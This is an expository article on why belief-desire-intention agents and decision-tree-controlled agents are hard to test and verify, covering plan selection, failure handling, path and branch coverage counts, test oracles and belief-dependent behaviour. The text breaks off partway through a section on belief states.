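# Why belief-desire-intention agents and decision-tree-controlled agents are hard to test and verify

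## How the two kinds of agent choose actions, and what testing is meant to show

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents and decision-tree-controlled agents are programs that choose their own actions as they run. A BDI agent holds beliefs about its surroundings, adopts goals, and pursues each goal with a plan that fits its current beliefs. A decision-tree-controlled agent checks the current state of its surroundings against a tree of conditions, often a very large one, and performs the action it reaches at the bottom. People who rely on such an agent need some assurance that it will behave correctly. Testing provides that assurance for most software, but agents have proved harder to test. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, quote a 2006 account by Munroe and colleagues, who had to test an agent application extensively and found that such systems "explore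 realms of behaviour outside people's expectations and often yield surprises". The difficulty has several sources, most of which stem from how an agent chooses its next action: the number of things one agent can do, the dependence of its choices on changing beliefs, the feedback between a controller and the world it acts on, and the interaction between agents.

### The BDI execution cycle

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines a belief-desire-intention agent's beliefs as its information about itself, other agents and its environment, which is probably incomplete and possibly wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In running code, a belief is a stored item of data, such as "it is raining".

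The programmer also supplies a plan library, and a typical BDI agent picks a plan from it rather than devising its own. Each plan has an event pattern, which identifies the events the plan can handle; a context condition, which the agent must believe to be true before it can use the plan; and a body, which lists the steps. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) uses the notation φ[α]ψ for such a rule, meaning that α is a reasonable plan for achieving ψ when the agent believes φ.

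Winikoff and Cranefield illustrate this with an agent that has to go home and has three plans for doing so.

| Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| A | a train is imminent | walk to the station; check that the train is on time; catch it; walk home |
| B | it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | cycle home |
| C | none (always usable) | walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch one; walk home |

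Suppose that it is raining, that a train is due, and that the agent has a bicycle. The execution cycle then goes as follows.

1. An event occurs. Here it is the arrival of the goal "go home", since BDI platforms treat a new goal as one kind of event. A change in beliefs is another.
2. The interpreter, the part of the platform that runs the plans, compares the event with the event pattern of every plan in the library. The plans that match are the relevant plans: A, B and C.
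3. The interpreter evaluates the context conditions of the relevant plans against current beliefs. Plan A passes, Plan B fails because of the rain, and Plan C passes as it always does.
4. Plans A and C are therefore the applicable plans, and the interpreter selects one of them. Platforms differ in how they select. Say it selects Plan A.
5. The interpreter executes the body of Plan A in order. In general a step is either an action, which can succeed or fail, or a new event such as a subgoal, which sets off the same cycle one level down.
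6. If any step fails, the plan fails, and failure handling begins.

When a plan fails, the agent tries another applicable plan for the same goal. This is called failure handling. At the station the agent finds that the trains are late, so the second step of Plan A fails, and Plan A fails with it. The agent keeps its goal, and the interpreter works out the applicable plans again from the agent's current beliefs, leaving out any plan already tried. It is still raining, so only Plan C remains. Then a bus strike makes Plan C fail. If the rain has stopped by then, Plan B, which was not applicable at either earlier choice, becomes applicable and the agent cycles home. The goal fails only when no untried applicable plan is left. If the goal was a step in a larger plan, that plan fails too, and failure handling starts again for the larger plan's goal.

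When a plan fails, the interpreter does not undo the actions already taken. They happened in the real world, so it cannot simply backtrack over them as a planning program can when it searches through possibilities in memory. An agent that reaches Plan B after two failures has therefore walked to a railway station and then to a bus stop. Plan B's context condition requires a bicycle but does not specify where the bicycle must be. The agent can therefore execute the same plan as one that started with Plan B, but in quite different circumstances.

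An agent's beliefs can change through its own plans as well as through perception. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. It goes to a shop, buys food, goes home and eats. The last step of the plan adds the belief that the agent has eaten. Any later context condition that checks whether the agent has eaten will then give a different result, although the agent has perceived nothing new.

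Each plan contains its own context condition, and the code that posts a goal doesn't list the ways to achieve it. A programmer can therefore add a Plan D for taxis without changing anything else, which Winikoff and Cranefield consider a key reason for the flexibility of BDI programming. The drawback is that no single place in the program text shows what the agent will do when it acquires a goal. A reader has to work that out from the plan library and the beliefs the agent might hold at the time.

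Many platforms retry plans as described above. Jason, a widely used BDI language, instead posts a failure event for which the programmer may write a plan. The language 2APL lets the programmer write repair rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Real interpreters also switch back and forth between several intentions.

### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree shows the possibilities that the cycle can work through. For the agent above, the root is the goal "go home". Below it are Plans A, B and C, any one of which is enough to achieve the goal. Below Plan A are its four steps, all of which must succeed. Plan B has one step and Plan C has four. A programmer could replace the step "walk to the station" with a subgoal "reach the station", which would have its own plans, perhaps one for walking and one for taking a taxi. The tree would then be deeper, with alternating layers of goals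 and plans, and with "or" branches below each goal and "and" branches below each plan.

A run of the agent is one way of working through this tree, with a choice of plan at each goal and a success or failure at each action. Winikoff and Cranefield use a small example to show why there are more runs than plans. A goal has two plans, the first consisting of actions a, b and c and the second of actions d and e. If the agent starts with the first plan and every action succeeds, the run is a, b, c. If b fails, the agent switches to the second plan, and the run is a, failed b, d, e. If c fails, the run is a, b, failed c, d, e. A tester has to consider every sequence that could occur, whereas a planner that only had to decide whether some plan exists would consider two options.

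### Decision trees and behaviour trees

Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, describe a decision tree as a set of nested if-then clauses in the shape of a tree. The inner nodes are conditions to evaluate and the leaves are decisions or actions. Take a robot that delivers parcels inside a building:

```
if an obstacle is within one metre: stop
else if the battery is below 20%: drive to the charger
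else if the robot carries no parcel: drive to the depot
else if the robot is at the address: put the parcel down
else: drive to the address
```

The tree has four conditions and five leaves. If the corridor is clear, the battery is at 60%, a parcel is on board and the address is still some way off, all four conditions are false, so the robot drives towards the address. A moment later the controller reads its sensors again and restarts from the root. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2019) contrast this with a finite state machine, an older way of organising behaviour in which the program is always in one of several named states and considers only the transitions out of that state. A decision tree runs from root to leaf each time and can reach any of its actions.

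The tree is a function π that maps a state to an action. The environment is a function h that maps a state and an action to the next state. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses this formulation for controllers in general. If x₀ is the first state, the next is x₁ = h(x₀, π(x₀)), then x₂ = h(x₁, π(x₁)), and so on. The controller and environment form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next input, but the tree describes only π.

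People write some decision trees by hand, as above, and use machine learning to build others. An algorithm such as ID3 builds a tree to fit examples of situations paired with the right action, choosing at each level the condition that best divides the examples. An article on the site Game Developer gives two examples that a game character could learn from: flee from an enemy with a ranged weapon, and attack an enemy with a sword.

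A behaviour tree is a different structure from a decision tree. Its root sends a signal, called a tick, down towards the leaves at short, regular intervals. The leaves are conditions and actions. Each node that receives a tick returns success, failure or running to its parent, and these statuses determine where the inner nodes send the tick next. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three main types of inner node and illustrates two of them, Sequence and Fallback, with a fighting game character. A Sequence node starts its next child only when the previous one has succeeded, as when the character must grasp an arrow before placing it on the string. A Fallback node starts its next child only when the previous one has failed, which suits alternatives such as fighting with a bow or a sword. A Parallel node passes the tick to all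 its children at once.

The running status lets a behaviour tree keep track of unfinished tasks and interrupt them. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that is carrying a ball to a bin when a person takes the ball and puts it on the floor. On the next tick the condition "ball close" fails, so the tick no longer reaches the action of approaching the bin, and the robot goes back for the ball. A plain behaviour tree keeps no explicit record of how far execution has got, as *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) points out, and depends on fresh reports at every tick. Designers who want a task to stay finished once it has succeeded can add nodes with memory.

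In a decision tree, actions do not report whether they succeeded or failed. Colledanchise and Ögren show that any decision tree can be rewritten as a behaviour tree in which every action always returns "running". They say the main disadvantage of decision trees is that no information flows out of the leaves, which makes failure very difficult to handle. If the delivery robot's wheels spin on a wet floor, its tree will select "drive to the address" on every cycle until the battery falls below 20%, and then "drive to the charger", because none of the four conditions tests whether the last action worked.

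Behaviour trees are closer to goal-plan trees. A Fallback resembles a goal with several plans, and a Sequence resembles a plan whose steps must all succeed. But a standard Fallback tries its children in a fixed order and re-evaluates them at each tick, while a BDI agent can pursue a goal with any plan its current beliefs allow and, under the usual retry rule, skips plans it has already tried for that goal. Also, a behaviour tree or decision tree is the program itself, whereas a goal-plan tree is an analyst's model of what an agent might do.

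### Where these agents have been used

In many autonomous systems the BDI agent is one layer among several. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an unmanned aircraft with an autopilot that flies to a chosen destination and a decision-maker above it that acts when the destination changes or something goes wrong. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) lists spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots as areas where researchers have explored agent control, much of it explicitly BDI. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built and analysed agents for urban search and rescue, satellites in low Earth orbit and adaptive cruise control in cars. These were research scenarios, so they are better evidence of the kind of task engineers had in mind for BDI agents than of the agents' use in practice.

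The oldest documented use of decision trees as controllers is in computer games. Programmers had used them there for well over twenty years by the time of the *Game Developer* article, which cites *Black & White*, a game in which a creature learned a tree that predicted the player's reactions. In control research, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) reports learned decision trees that balance a pole on a moving cart and play a simplified version of Pong.

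Behaviour trees have the better record in industry. The game *Halo* used them, and *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) reports that ROS, the main open-source platform for robot software, had adopted them as the main way to customise its navigation software. Colledanchise and Ögren also cite Scania's project for a driverless heavy truck, the Intera software that Rethink Robotics released for its factory robots in 2017, and the household robot Jibo. Because behaviour trees have a running status and their own way of handling failure, these cases apply only partly to plain decision trees.

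### Testing, coverage and the test oracle

Testing means running a system and checking whether its behaviour conforms to a specification. Verification is the broader task of showing, by testing or any other means, that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks whether those requirements capture what the users need. For example, if the agent above is required only to get home, a version that always waits for the last bus meets the requirement but may not satisfy its owner. Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to compare a system with its specification, most often through model checking, an automatic search of all the states a program can reach.

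Informal testing means running chosen scenarios and judging the results, without an argument that the scenarios are sufficient. A developer might try the agent on a dry day, on a wet day and on a day when the trains are late, see it arrive home each time, and stop testing. Those runs show that the agent succeeded in the three scenarios, but they don't give the developer a reason to expect the same in scenarios nobody tried.

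Coverage criteria are an attempt to supply such a reason, by fixing in advance what a set of tests must exercise. Path coverage demands that the tests follow every route through the program. It is an old idea, which Winikoff and Cranefield trace to a paper by Miller and Maloney in 1963. Branch coverage is weaker and demands only that every outcome of every choice occurs at least once. A program with two successive if-statements shows the difference:

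```
read x and y
if x > 0 then d := 1 else d := 0
if y > 0 then r := 10 / d else r := 0
print r
```

Each if-statement has two outcomes, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 paths. Two tests are enough for branch coverage. With x = 1 and y = 1, both if-statements take their first outcome and the program prints 10; with x = 0 and y = 0, both take their second outcome and it prints 0. Neither test crashes, but the input x = 0 and y = 1 sets d to 0 and then divides by it, which crashes the program. Path coverage would require testing that combination. With ten such if-statements in a row, each on its own input, two tests would still cover every branch, while path coverage would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests.

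The fault arises because the second statement depends on what the first one did. Plans that follow failed plans depend on earlier events in the same way, so Winikoff and Cranefield judge agents by paths rather than by a weaker criterion. Even full path coverage can leave input values untested. The one-statement program x := x × x has only one path, so a single test covers it, but that test tries only one value of x. A loop also makes the number of paths infinite unless the tester limits how often it repeats.

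Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Judging whether the program behaved correctly requires a test oracle, which can be a table of expected results, a second program known to be reliable, or a person who watches and judges. For the four lines above, the oracle is arithmetic. Winikoff and Cranefield explain why an agent's own report that it achieved its goal is not an adequate oracle. A traffic-control agent may achieve a goal by turning every light at a crossing green, which counts as a successful execution but is incorrect behaviour. Conversely, if an accident closes the only useful bridge between two points, an agent that fails to route cars from one to the other has behaved correctly.

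Fisher and colleagues would require still more of the oracle. They argue that with ordinary software people care about what the program does and when, but with autonomous software it is often vital to know why it chose to do it. An agent that takes the bus because it wrongly believes there are no trains has made a reasonable choice on bad information. An agent that takes the same bus while believing that a quicker train is about to leave may have a faulty plan library. The two agents behave identically, so an oracle can tell them apart only if it has access to their beliefs.

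Conventional testing assumes that the tester knows the whole input, that the same input will always give the same output, that there is a stated correct output to compare with the result, and that the correctness of parts carries over to the whole. When a tester gives the short program x = 1 and y = 1 and reads 10 on the screen, the first three assumptions let the tester check whether 10 is correct and expect the same result tomorrow. The fourth lets a programmer build a thoroughly tested division routine into a larger program and expect it to go on dividing correctly. Each of these assumptions needs examining for BDI agents and decision-tree controllers.

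## How many tests a BDI program needs

The go-home agent has three plans with nine steps in total, and any step can fail. Without failure handling, there are 12 possible runs, because either one of the three plans succeeds or one of the nine steps fails and ends the run. With failure handling, the agent tries another plan when one fails. If it can try the plans in any order, there are 165 possible runs. The agent gets home in 69 of them, and all three plans fail in the other 96. Path coverage would require a test for each of the 165 runs.

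Winikoff and Cranefield worked out the number of paths for goal-plan trees of any size. Their standard of adequacy is path coverage, so the number of paths is also the number of tests needed. They call a program hard to test if any adequate set of tests would be infeasibly large.

### The count without failure handling

Their basic analysis uses a uniform tree, in which each goal has j applicable plans and each plan has k subgoals, except that the plans at the bottom have none. The depth d is the number of layers of goals. The main figures assume that a plan has one action before each subgoal and one after the last, and that each bottom plan has a single action. With k = 2, a plan above the bottom level is therefore the sequence action, subgoal, action, subgoal, action.

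The plans for a goal are alternatives, so their path counts add up. The subgoals of a plan must all succeed, so their counts multiply. With S for the number of successful paths, the recurrences are:

```
S_plan(0) = 1
S_goal(d) = j × S_plan(d−1)
S_plan(d) = S_goal(d)^k
```

For j = k = 2 this gives 2 successful paths at depth 1, then 2 × 2² = 8 at depth 2 and 2 × 8² = 128 at depth 3.

Failed paths take more work, because a plan can fail at any step and the steps before it may have succeeded in many different ways. If each subgoal has S successful paths and F failed ones, the five-step plan can fail as follows:

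- the first action fails (1 path)
- the first subgoal fails (F paths)
- the first subgoal succeeds and the second action fails (S paths)
- the first subgoal succeeds and the second subgoal fails (S × F paths)
- both subgoals succeed and the last action fails (S × S paths)

Adding these up for any k gives the recurrences for failed paths:

```
F_plan(0) = 1
F_goal(d) = j × F_plan(d−1)
F_plan(d) = 1 + (F_goal(d) + S_goal(d)) × (1 + S_goal(d) + … + S_goal(d)^(k−1))
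```

The tree with j = k = 2 and depth 3 has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. It has 128 successful paths and 614 failed ones, and a tester with a script could run all 742.

### What failure handling adds

Under the usual retry rule a goal fails only when all j of its plans have failed. Each plan can fail in F_plan ways and the agent can try the plans in j! orders, which gives a new equation for failed goals. A goal now succeeds if some plan succeeds after any number of others have failed, from none up to j − 1:

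```
F_goal(d) = j! × F_plan(d−1)^j
S_goal(d) = sum over i = 1 to j of  j!/(j−i)! × F_plan(d−1)^(i−1) × S_plan(d−1)
```

The equations for plans stay the same, since the agent handles failure at the level of goals. For j = 2 the sum has only two terms:

```
S_goal(d) = 2 × S_plan(d−1)  +  2 × F_plan(d−1) × S_plan(d−1)
```

For j = k = 2 the numbers are small enough to work by hand.

At depth 1 each plan is a single action, with one way to succeed and one way to fail. The goal has 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 4 successful paths and 2 × 1² = 2 failed paths. If the two actions are a and b, the successful paths are a alone, b alone, b after a fails, and a after b fails.

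At depth 2, each plan contains two of these goals, so each plan has 4² = 16 successful paths and 1 + (2 + 4) × (1 + 4) = 31 failed ones. The depth-2 goal therefore has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful paths and 2 × 31² = 1,922 failed ones.

At depth 3 each plan has 1,024² = 1,048,576 successful paths and 1 + (1,922 + 1,024) × (1 + 1,024) = 3,019,651 failed ones. The goal has 2 × 1,048,576 + 2 × 3,019,651 × 1,048,576 = 6,332,669,231,104 successful paths and about 1.82 × 10¹³ failed ones.

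| Depth | Successful, no failure handling | Failed, no failure handling | Successful, with failure handling | Failed, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 1.82 × 10¹³ |

The jump comes from the term that multiplies F_plan by S_plan. At depth 3, the first plan chosen for the top goal works in only 2,097,152 of the successful paths. All the others begin with a plan that failed. A failed path would end and count once without failure handling, but with it the path becomes the start of many longer ones, because any of the 3,019,651 ways for one plan to fail can precede any of the 1,048,576 ways for the other to succeed. The same multiplication at lower levels has already raised the number of ways for each plan to succeed from 64 to 1,048,576.

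More plans per goal make the growth steeper. If a plan can fail in a ways and succeed in b ways, and a goal with j such plans has f(j) successful paths, then

```
f(j+1) = (j+1) × (b + a × f(j))
```

For the depth-2 goal, a is 31 and b is 16. The goal has 16 successful paths with one plan, 1,024 with two, and 95,280 with three. Adding a taxi plan to the go-home agent would be easy, but it would multiply the tester's work in the same way. A uniform tree with j = k = d = 3, which has 91 goals and 363 actions, has 1,594,323 successful paths without failure handling and about 10¹⁰⁷ with it.

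The retry rule at least keeps the number of paths finite. If the agent posted the goal again without recording which plans it had tried, it could choose the same failing plan forever, and the number of paths would be infinite.

### How well the count fits real programs

Winikoff and Cranefield assume that all branches of the tree have equal depth, that all plans above the bottom level have the same number of subgoals, and that all goals have the same number of applicable plans. They call these uniformity assumptions "clearly unrealistic". They tested the count in several ways.

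They first checked whether their model described what a BDI platform does. They programmed two small goal-plan trees in JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and wrote a test harness that forced every possible choice of plan and every possible action failure in turn. JACK produced exactly the runs that the model predicted, 6 for the smaller tree and 162 for the larger. This is good evidence that the model represents the retry rule correctly, at least for JACK and the platforms related to it. They built both trees for the test, so the result is not evidence about the trees that programmers write.

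Winikoff and Cranefield analysed a workflow application at Daimler, described by Burmeister and colleagues in 2008, that used BDI agents to run business processes. The published diagram shows 57 goals in an irregular tree that branches into alternative plans only at the bottom. Without failure handling, the tree has 294,912 successful paths. With failure handling, it has about 9.7 × 10¹¹ if each bottom plan contains one action, 6.3 × 10¹⁵ if each contains two, and 3.0 × 10²⁰ if each contains four. Winikoff and Cranefield consider even these figures underestimates, because the real plans contained further decisions.

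The Daimler team used one process model to cover ten specified scenarios, and reported that a major challenge in testing was finding context conditions that produced correct execution in all ten. They asked for better dependency analysis and automated simulation. This supports the view that the application was hard to test, but it is weaker evidence that the number of paths was the reason. The path count starts from plans that are already applicable, so it leaves out the context conditions the team had trouble with. The team also complained that changing one variable could activate some goals and skip others across much of the process.

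Winikoff and Cranefield also relaxed the assumptions one at a time. They let the number of plans vary from level to level, which gave them the formula for adding a plan. They then allowed a tree to refer back to itself. One example has a single goal and two plans. The first plan performs an action and posts the same goal again, and the second performs a single action. With runs limited to 62 actions, even this small program has about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths, more than the uniform tree with 62 actions.

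Some of the model's simplifications lower the count. For example, a goal in the model never fails for lack of an applicable plan, and adding that possibility would create more failed paths. Other simplifications could raise the count. The model allows plans in any order, but a real environment may rule some orders out. The go-home agent cannot begin with the bicycle when it is raining, so not all of its 165 runs are possible then. A tester would need a model of the environment to exclude such runs.

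### Comparison with ordinary programs

To check whether BDI programs have unusually many paths for their size, Winikoff and Cranefield counted paths through procedural programs built from single statements, sequences and if-choices, without loops. Path counts multiply in a sequence and add in a choice. A program with a given number of statements has the most paths when it is a series of three-way choices between single statements, and m statements then give about 3^(m/3) paths. For 62 statements the maximum is 6,973,568,802. The BDI program with 62 actions has about 3,500 times as many paths, counting both successful and failed ones.

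Most procedural programs have far fewer paths than that maximum. Among all 8,448 abstract programs with seven statements, only 32 reach the maximum of 12 paths, and the mean is 4.4. Programmers do not choose at random from all possible programs, so the mean is only a rough guide to practice. Still, the BDI count exceeds even the procedural maximum in all four uniform trees compared. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, later added exception handling to the procedural programs and found that BDI programs still had more paths.

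### Failures that tests seldom reach

An agent can have a large number of failed paths without failing often. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the probability of failure for trees with j = k = 3, in which each action fails independently with a fixed probability.

| Depth | 5% action failure, no failure handling | 5%, with failure handling | 1% action failure, no failure handling | 1%, with failure handling |
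|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.64% | 7% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 72% | 0.81% | 22% | 0.006% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.86% | 55% | 0.006% |

Without failure handling, a run at depth 4 succeeds only if 79 actions in a row succeed. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, the probability of success is 0.95⁷⁹, or less than 2%. With failure handling, a goal fails only if all three of its plans fail. A bottom-level goal fails with probability 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. A plan one level up has four actions of its own and three such goals. It fails about 18.6% of the time, almost always because one of its own actions fails. The goal above it fails with probability 0.186³, or 0.64%. Each further level increases the probability of failure only slightly.

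These figures show why programmers want failure handling, but they depend on favourable assumptions. If each attempt to find a plan also has a 5% chance of finding none applicable, the failure rate at depth 4 rises from 0.86% to 16.5%. The figures also assume that plans fail independently. A storm that stops the trains may also stop the buses and make cycling impossible, in which case having three plans protects the agent no better than having one.

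When failures are rare but failed paths are numerous, ordinary runs test few of those paths. In the tree with j = k = d = 3, failed paths outnumber successful ones by about five to two, but they account for only 0.81% of runs when actions fail 5% of the time. Ten thousand ordinary runs would produce about 80 failures, while the agent can fail in about 2.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ ways. If actions failed 1% of the time, ten thousand runs would probably produce no failures. The tester can make actions fail deliberately, as the JACK harness did, but must then choose which combinations to force, and there are as many combinations as paths.

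Limiting the tests to plausible runs is sensible, but it still leaves too many paths to test them all. In most paths through the tree just described, more than 40% of the actions fail, which would hardly ever happen in a reasonably reliable environment. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore counted only the paths in which at most 10% of actions fail. This removes all but a minute fraction of the total, yet about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths remain.

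Another possible way to reduce the number of tests is to test the subgoals separately. The depth-3 tree with j = k = 2 has four depth-2 subgoals below its top goal, each with 2,946 paths, so 11,784 tests would cover all four. Winikoff and Cranefield argue that a subgoal is difficult to test in every situation where the agent might attempt it. A subgoal that works when the agent starts fresh may fail after another plan has moved the agent, used up its fuel or changed its beliefs, so the whole program may fail even if every subgoal passes its separate tests.

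### The count under branch coverage

Winikoff, who helped produce the path count, later raised the strongest challenge to it. *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) calculates how many tests the same trees need under branch coverage, an analysis Winikoff extended the following year. The smallest tree needs 141 tests for branch coverage and more than 10¹³ for path coverage.

The full derivation is in the workshop volume *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (edited by Baldoni, Müller and colleagues, 2016). It treats each part of a program as a graph with two exits, one for success and one for failure. Let p be the number of tests needed to cover every edge of the graph, of which y leave by the success exit and n by the failure exit. A single action needs two tests, one in which it succeeds and one in which it fails. If plan P₂ serves as a backup for plan P₁, the number of tests for the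 two together is

```
p(P₁ backed up by P₂) = y(P₁) + max(n(P₁), p(P₂))
```

A test in which P₁ fails continues into P₂, so the same test helps cover both plans. The tester needs as many tests as it takes to make P₁ fail or to cover P₂, whichever is larger. Path coverage instead multiplies the two numbers, because it requires testing every way P₁ can fail with every way through P₂.

With two applicable plans per goal, the equations give 6 tests at depth 1, the same as the number of paths. At depth 2 they give 22 tests for 2,946 paths, and at depth 3 they give 78 tests for more than 10¹³ paths. The figure of 141 is higher than 78 because it also allows a goal to fail when none of its plans is applicable. The path count excludes such failures, so 78 is the right number to compare with it. For testing a real agent, 141 is the better guide because a context condition can be false.

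Winikoff compared these numbers with procedural programs of equal size. Without exception handling, a procedural program never needs more tests for branch coverage than it has statements. But BDI agents can recover from failure, so Winikoff made the comparison fairer by adding exception handlers, which take over when a statement signals an error. In the worst case, with handlers nested around single statements, a program of 62 statements could need 1,892 tests. Nobody would normally write such a program, and studies of real object-oriented code had found that between 0.25% and 1% of statements were exception handlers. Winikoff therefore also calculated the largest number of tests needed when 1% of statements are handlers.

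| j, k, d | Actions or statements | BDI, all plans applicable | BDI, plans may be inapplicable | Procedural, no exceptions (at most) | Procedural, 1% exception handlers (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 62 | 78 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 363 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 776 | 808 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 627 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

The BDI program needs more tests than any procedural program without exceptions, although the difference can be small with two plans per goal. With a realistic number of exception handlers, the procedural program can need more tests than the BDI program. For the tree with j = 2, k = 3 and d = 4, the BDI program needs 1,585 tests and the procedural program may need as many as 6,940. If all plans are applicable, the BDI program also needs fewer tests for the smallest tree, 78 against 122. The BDI programs with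 three plans per goal still need more tests than the procedural programs, whether or not all plans are assumed to be applicable.

Winikoff concludes that BDI programs are "mostly harder to test" than procedural programs under branch coverage too. This is fair, especially since the procedural figures are maximums and a typical program would need fewer tests. But the difference is no longer overwhelming, and it depends on how many plans the programmer writes for each goal.

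Failure handling also matters much less under branch coverage. In the smallest tree, turning it off reduces the requirement only from 78 tests to 64. Winikoff concludes that, in general, disabling it makes no significant difference. His own figures for j = k = d = 3 are less clear-cut, since the requirement falls from 2,961 tests to 378. That nearly eightfold reduction would save testers a lot of work, though it is far smaller than the reduction under path coverage.

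### What each criterion leaves out

Path coverage is a very demanding standard. People usually reject it because loops make the number of paths infinite, but Winikoff and Cranefield argue that this objection doesn't apply to their goal-plan trees, which have no loops. In their own comparison, though, a procedural program of 62 statements, also without loops, can have almost seven billion paths, and no one would test them all before releasing it. So having too many paths to test does not, on its own, distinguish a BDI program from software that people already accept.

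Their better argument is that a plan's result can depend on what the agent did before it. Branch coverage partly accounts for this history. Winikoff's graph includes a separate copy of a plan for each sequence of failed plans that can precede it, so the tests must cover the bicycle plan as a first choice, after the train plan fails, after the bus plan fails, and after both fail in either order. For the go-home agent, the equations give 37 tests instead of 165.

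Those 37 tests can still miss an obvious fault. The train plan has four steps and can fail at any of them. If the walk to the station fails at the front door, the agent is still at home with its bicycle and can cycle instead. If the trains are late, the agent is at the station and the bicycle is at home. Branch coverage requires a test of each failure and a test in which cycling succeeds after the train plan has failed, but it does not require a test of cycling after each failure. A tester could use the bicycle plan after the failure at the front door and the bus after every later failure, and never discover that the agent tries to ride a bicycle it does not have. Path coverage would expose the fault because it requires testing the bicycle plan after every one of the four failures.

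So branch coverage is feasible but can miss the kind of fault that failure handling introduces, while path coverage would catch this fault but is impossible for all but tiny agents. Winikoff regards the number of tests needed for branch coverage as optimistic and the number for path coverage as pessimistic, and wrote in the workshop version that the feasibility of testing whole BDI programs "remains unsettled", which seems right. A tester would need to know how many of the histories affect the agent's behaviour. If the bicycle plan began by checking where the bicycle was, many different histories would lead to the same behaviour, and one test could cover them all. Winikoff and Cranefield suggested looking for such structure among the paths, but as a research direction, not yet a testing method.

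Neither count measures how many faults a set of tests would find. Mutation testing could measure this. The tester plants small faults in a program, such as a reversed condition or a missing step, and counts how many the tests detect. For BDI programs, this would show how many such faults a few hundred branch-coverage tests miss.

### Reducing the number of tests and running them

The simplest way to reduce the number of tests is to write a simpler agent. Winikoff and Cranefield consider keeping goal-plan trees shallow, with few plans per goal, and switching failure handling off. Both would work, but they would sacrifice the flexibility and robustness that lead people to choose BDI agents. Alechina, Dastani and colleagues describe the same conflict in formal verification in *Reasoning about plan revision in BDI agent programs*: agents need some way to handle failed plans because their actions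 have uncertain effects, but this handling makes it hard to show that the program is correct.

Testers can also choose tests by a standard other than the program's structure. *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022) tests an agent system against its requirements, written as user and system stories. This gives the tester a manageable list of things to test and a basis for judging each result. The number of paths is still a problem, because an agent may satisfy a requirement on the tested run and violate it on another.

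Even the modest figures for branch coverage rest on Winikoff's assumption that the tester can set every condition at the moment the agent checks it. A test for an ordinary program can be a set of starting values, but a test for an agent is a whole course of events. To test the go-home agent's last resort, the tester has to delay the trains once the agent has reached the station, then start a bus strike, then stop the rain. A hundred such tests take considerably more work than a hundred sets of input values.

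Simulation is the natural way to get that control, but it has been awkward for BDI agents. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) say that developers still lack a general and practical way to test BDI systems in simulation before deployment. Developers have built a simulator into a BDI platform, connected the platform to a separate simulator, or maintained two versions of the agent's code, in which case the tests may pass on code that differs from what they deploy. Baiardi and colleagues built a prototype that runs the same agent code in simulation and in real use, and lets testers reproduce simulated events exactly. They also found that the result can depend on how finely the simulator divides up the agent's reasoning cycle, and that an unsuitable choice can hide problems. Their prototype makes individual tests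 easier to run and to trust, but it does not establish how many tests are enough.

That question has since come up again for agents built on language models, which have no fixed plan library. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard of test adequacy for such agents, and that developers judge adequacy project by project. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) proposes a standard that draws on branch coverage and mutation testing. The standard requires tests to exercise each agent in a workflow, each permitted or restricted use of a tool, and each route by which one agent can delegate work to another. These are closer to edges than to paths, so a set of tests could meet the standard and still omit most of the possible orders of events.

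*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how well existing tests cover the ordinary program code around a language model. Of 98 conditions that controlled how the agents' work was organised, the tests fully covered 14 and left 62 entirely uncovered. Coverage was about 22% for conditions that depended on the agent's current context and about 21% for those that depended on feedback from what it had just observed. It was higher where the inputs were explicit and easy to control. These systems are very different from BDI agents, but a condition on the agent's current context serves much the same purpose as a BDI context condition, and testing it requires recreating the events that led up to that context.

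## What changing beliefs do to a test

The go-home agent can receive the same goal on two evenings, cycle home on one and take the bus on the other, and be right both times because its beliefs were different. A BDI agent's output depends on its beliefs as well as its input. A tester must also control what the agent believes, judge the run by those beliefs, and notice when a later change to the program makes the result out of date.

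### Setting up the beliefs

The context conditions of the agent's three plans depend on three yes-or-no beliefs: whether a train is imminent, whether it is raining, and whether the agent has a bicycle. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 belief states. The agent does not retry a failed plan, so it chooses a plan at most three times. Its beliefs can change between choices, so there are up to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 belief histories.

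The beliefs stay the same throughout in only 8 of those histories. A test that sets the beliefs at the start and never changes them cannot reach the other 504. For example, it would miss the run in which the trains are late, the buses are on strike and the agent cycles home, because the bicycle plan becomes applicable only when the rain stops.

Many belief states leave the agent with the same options, which allows a tester to group them.

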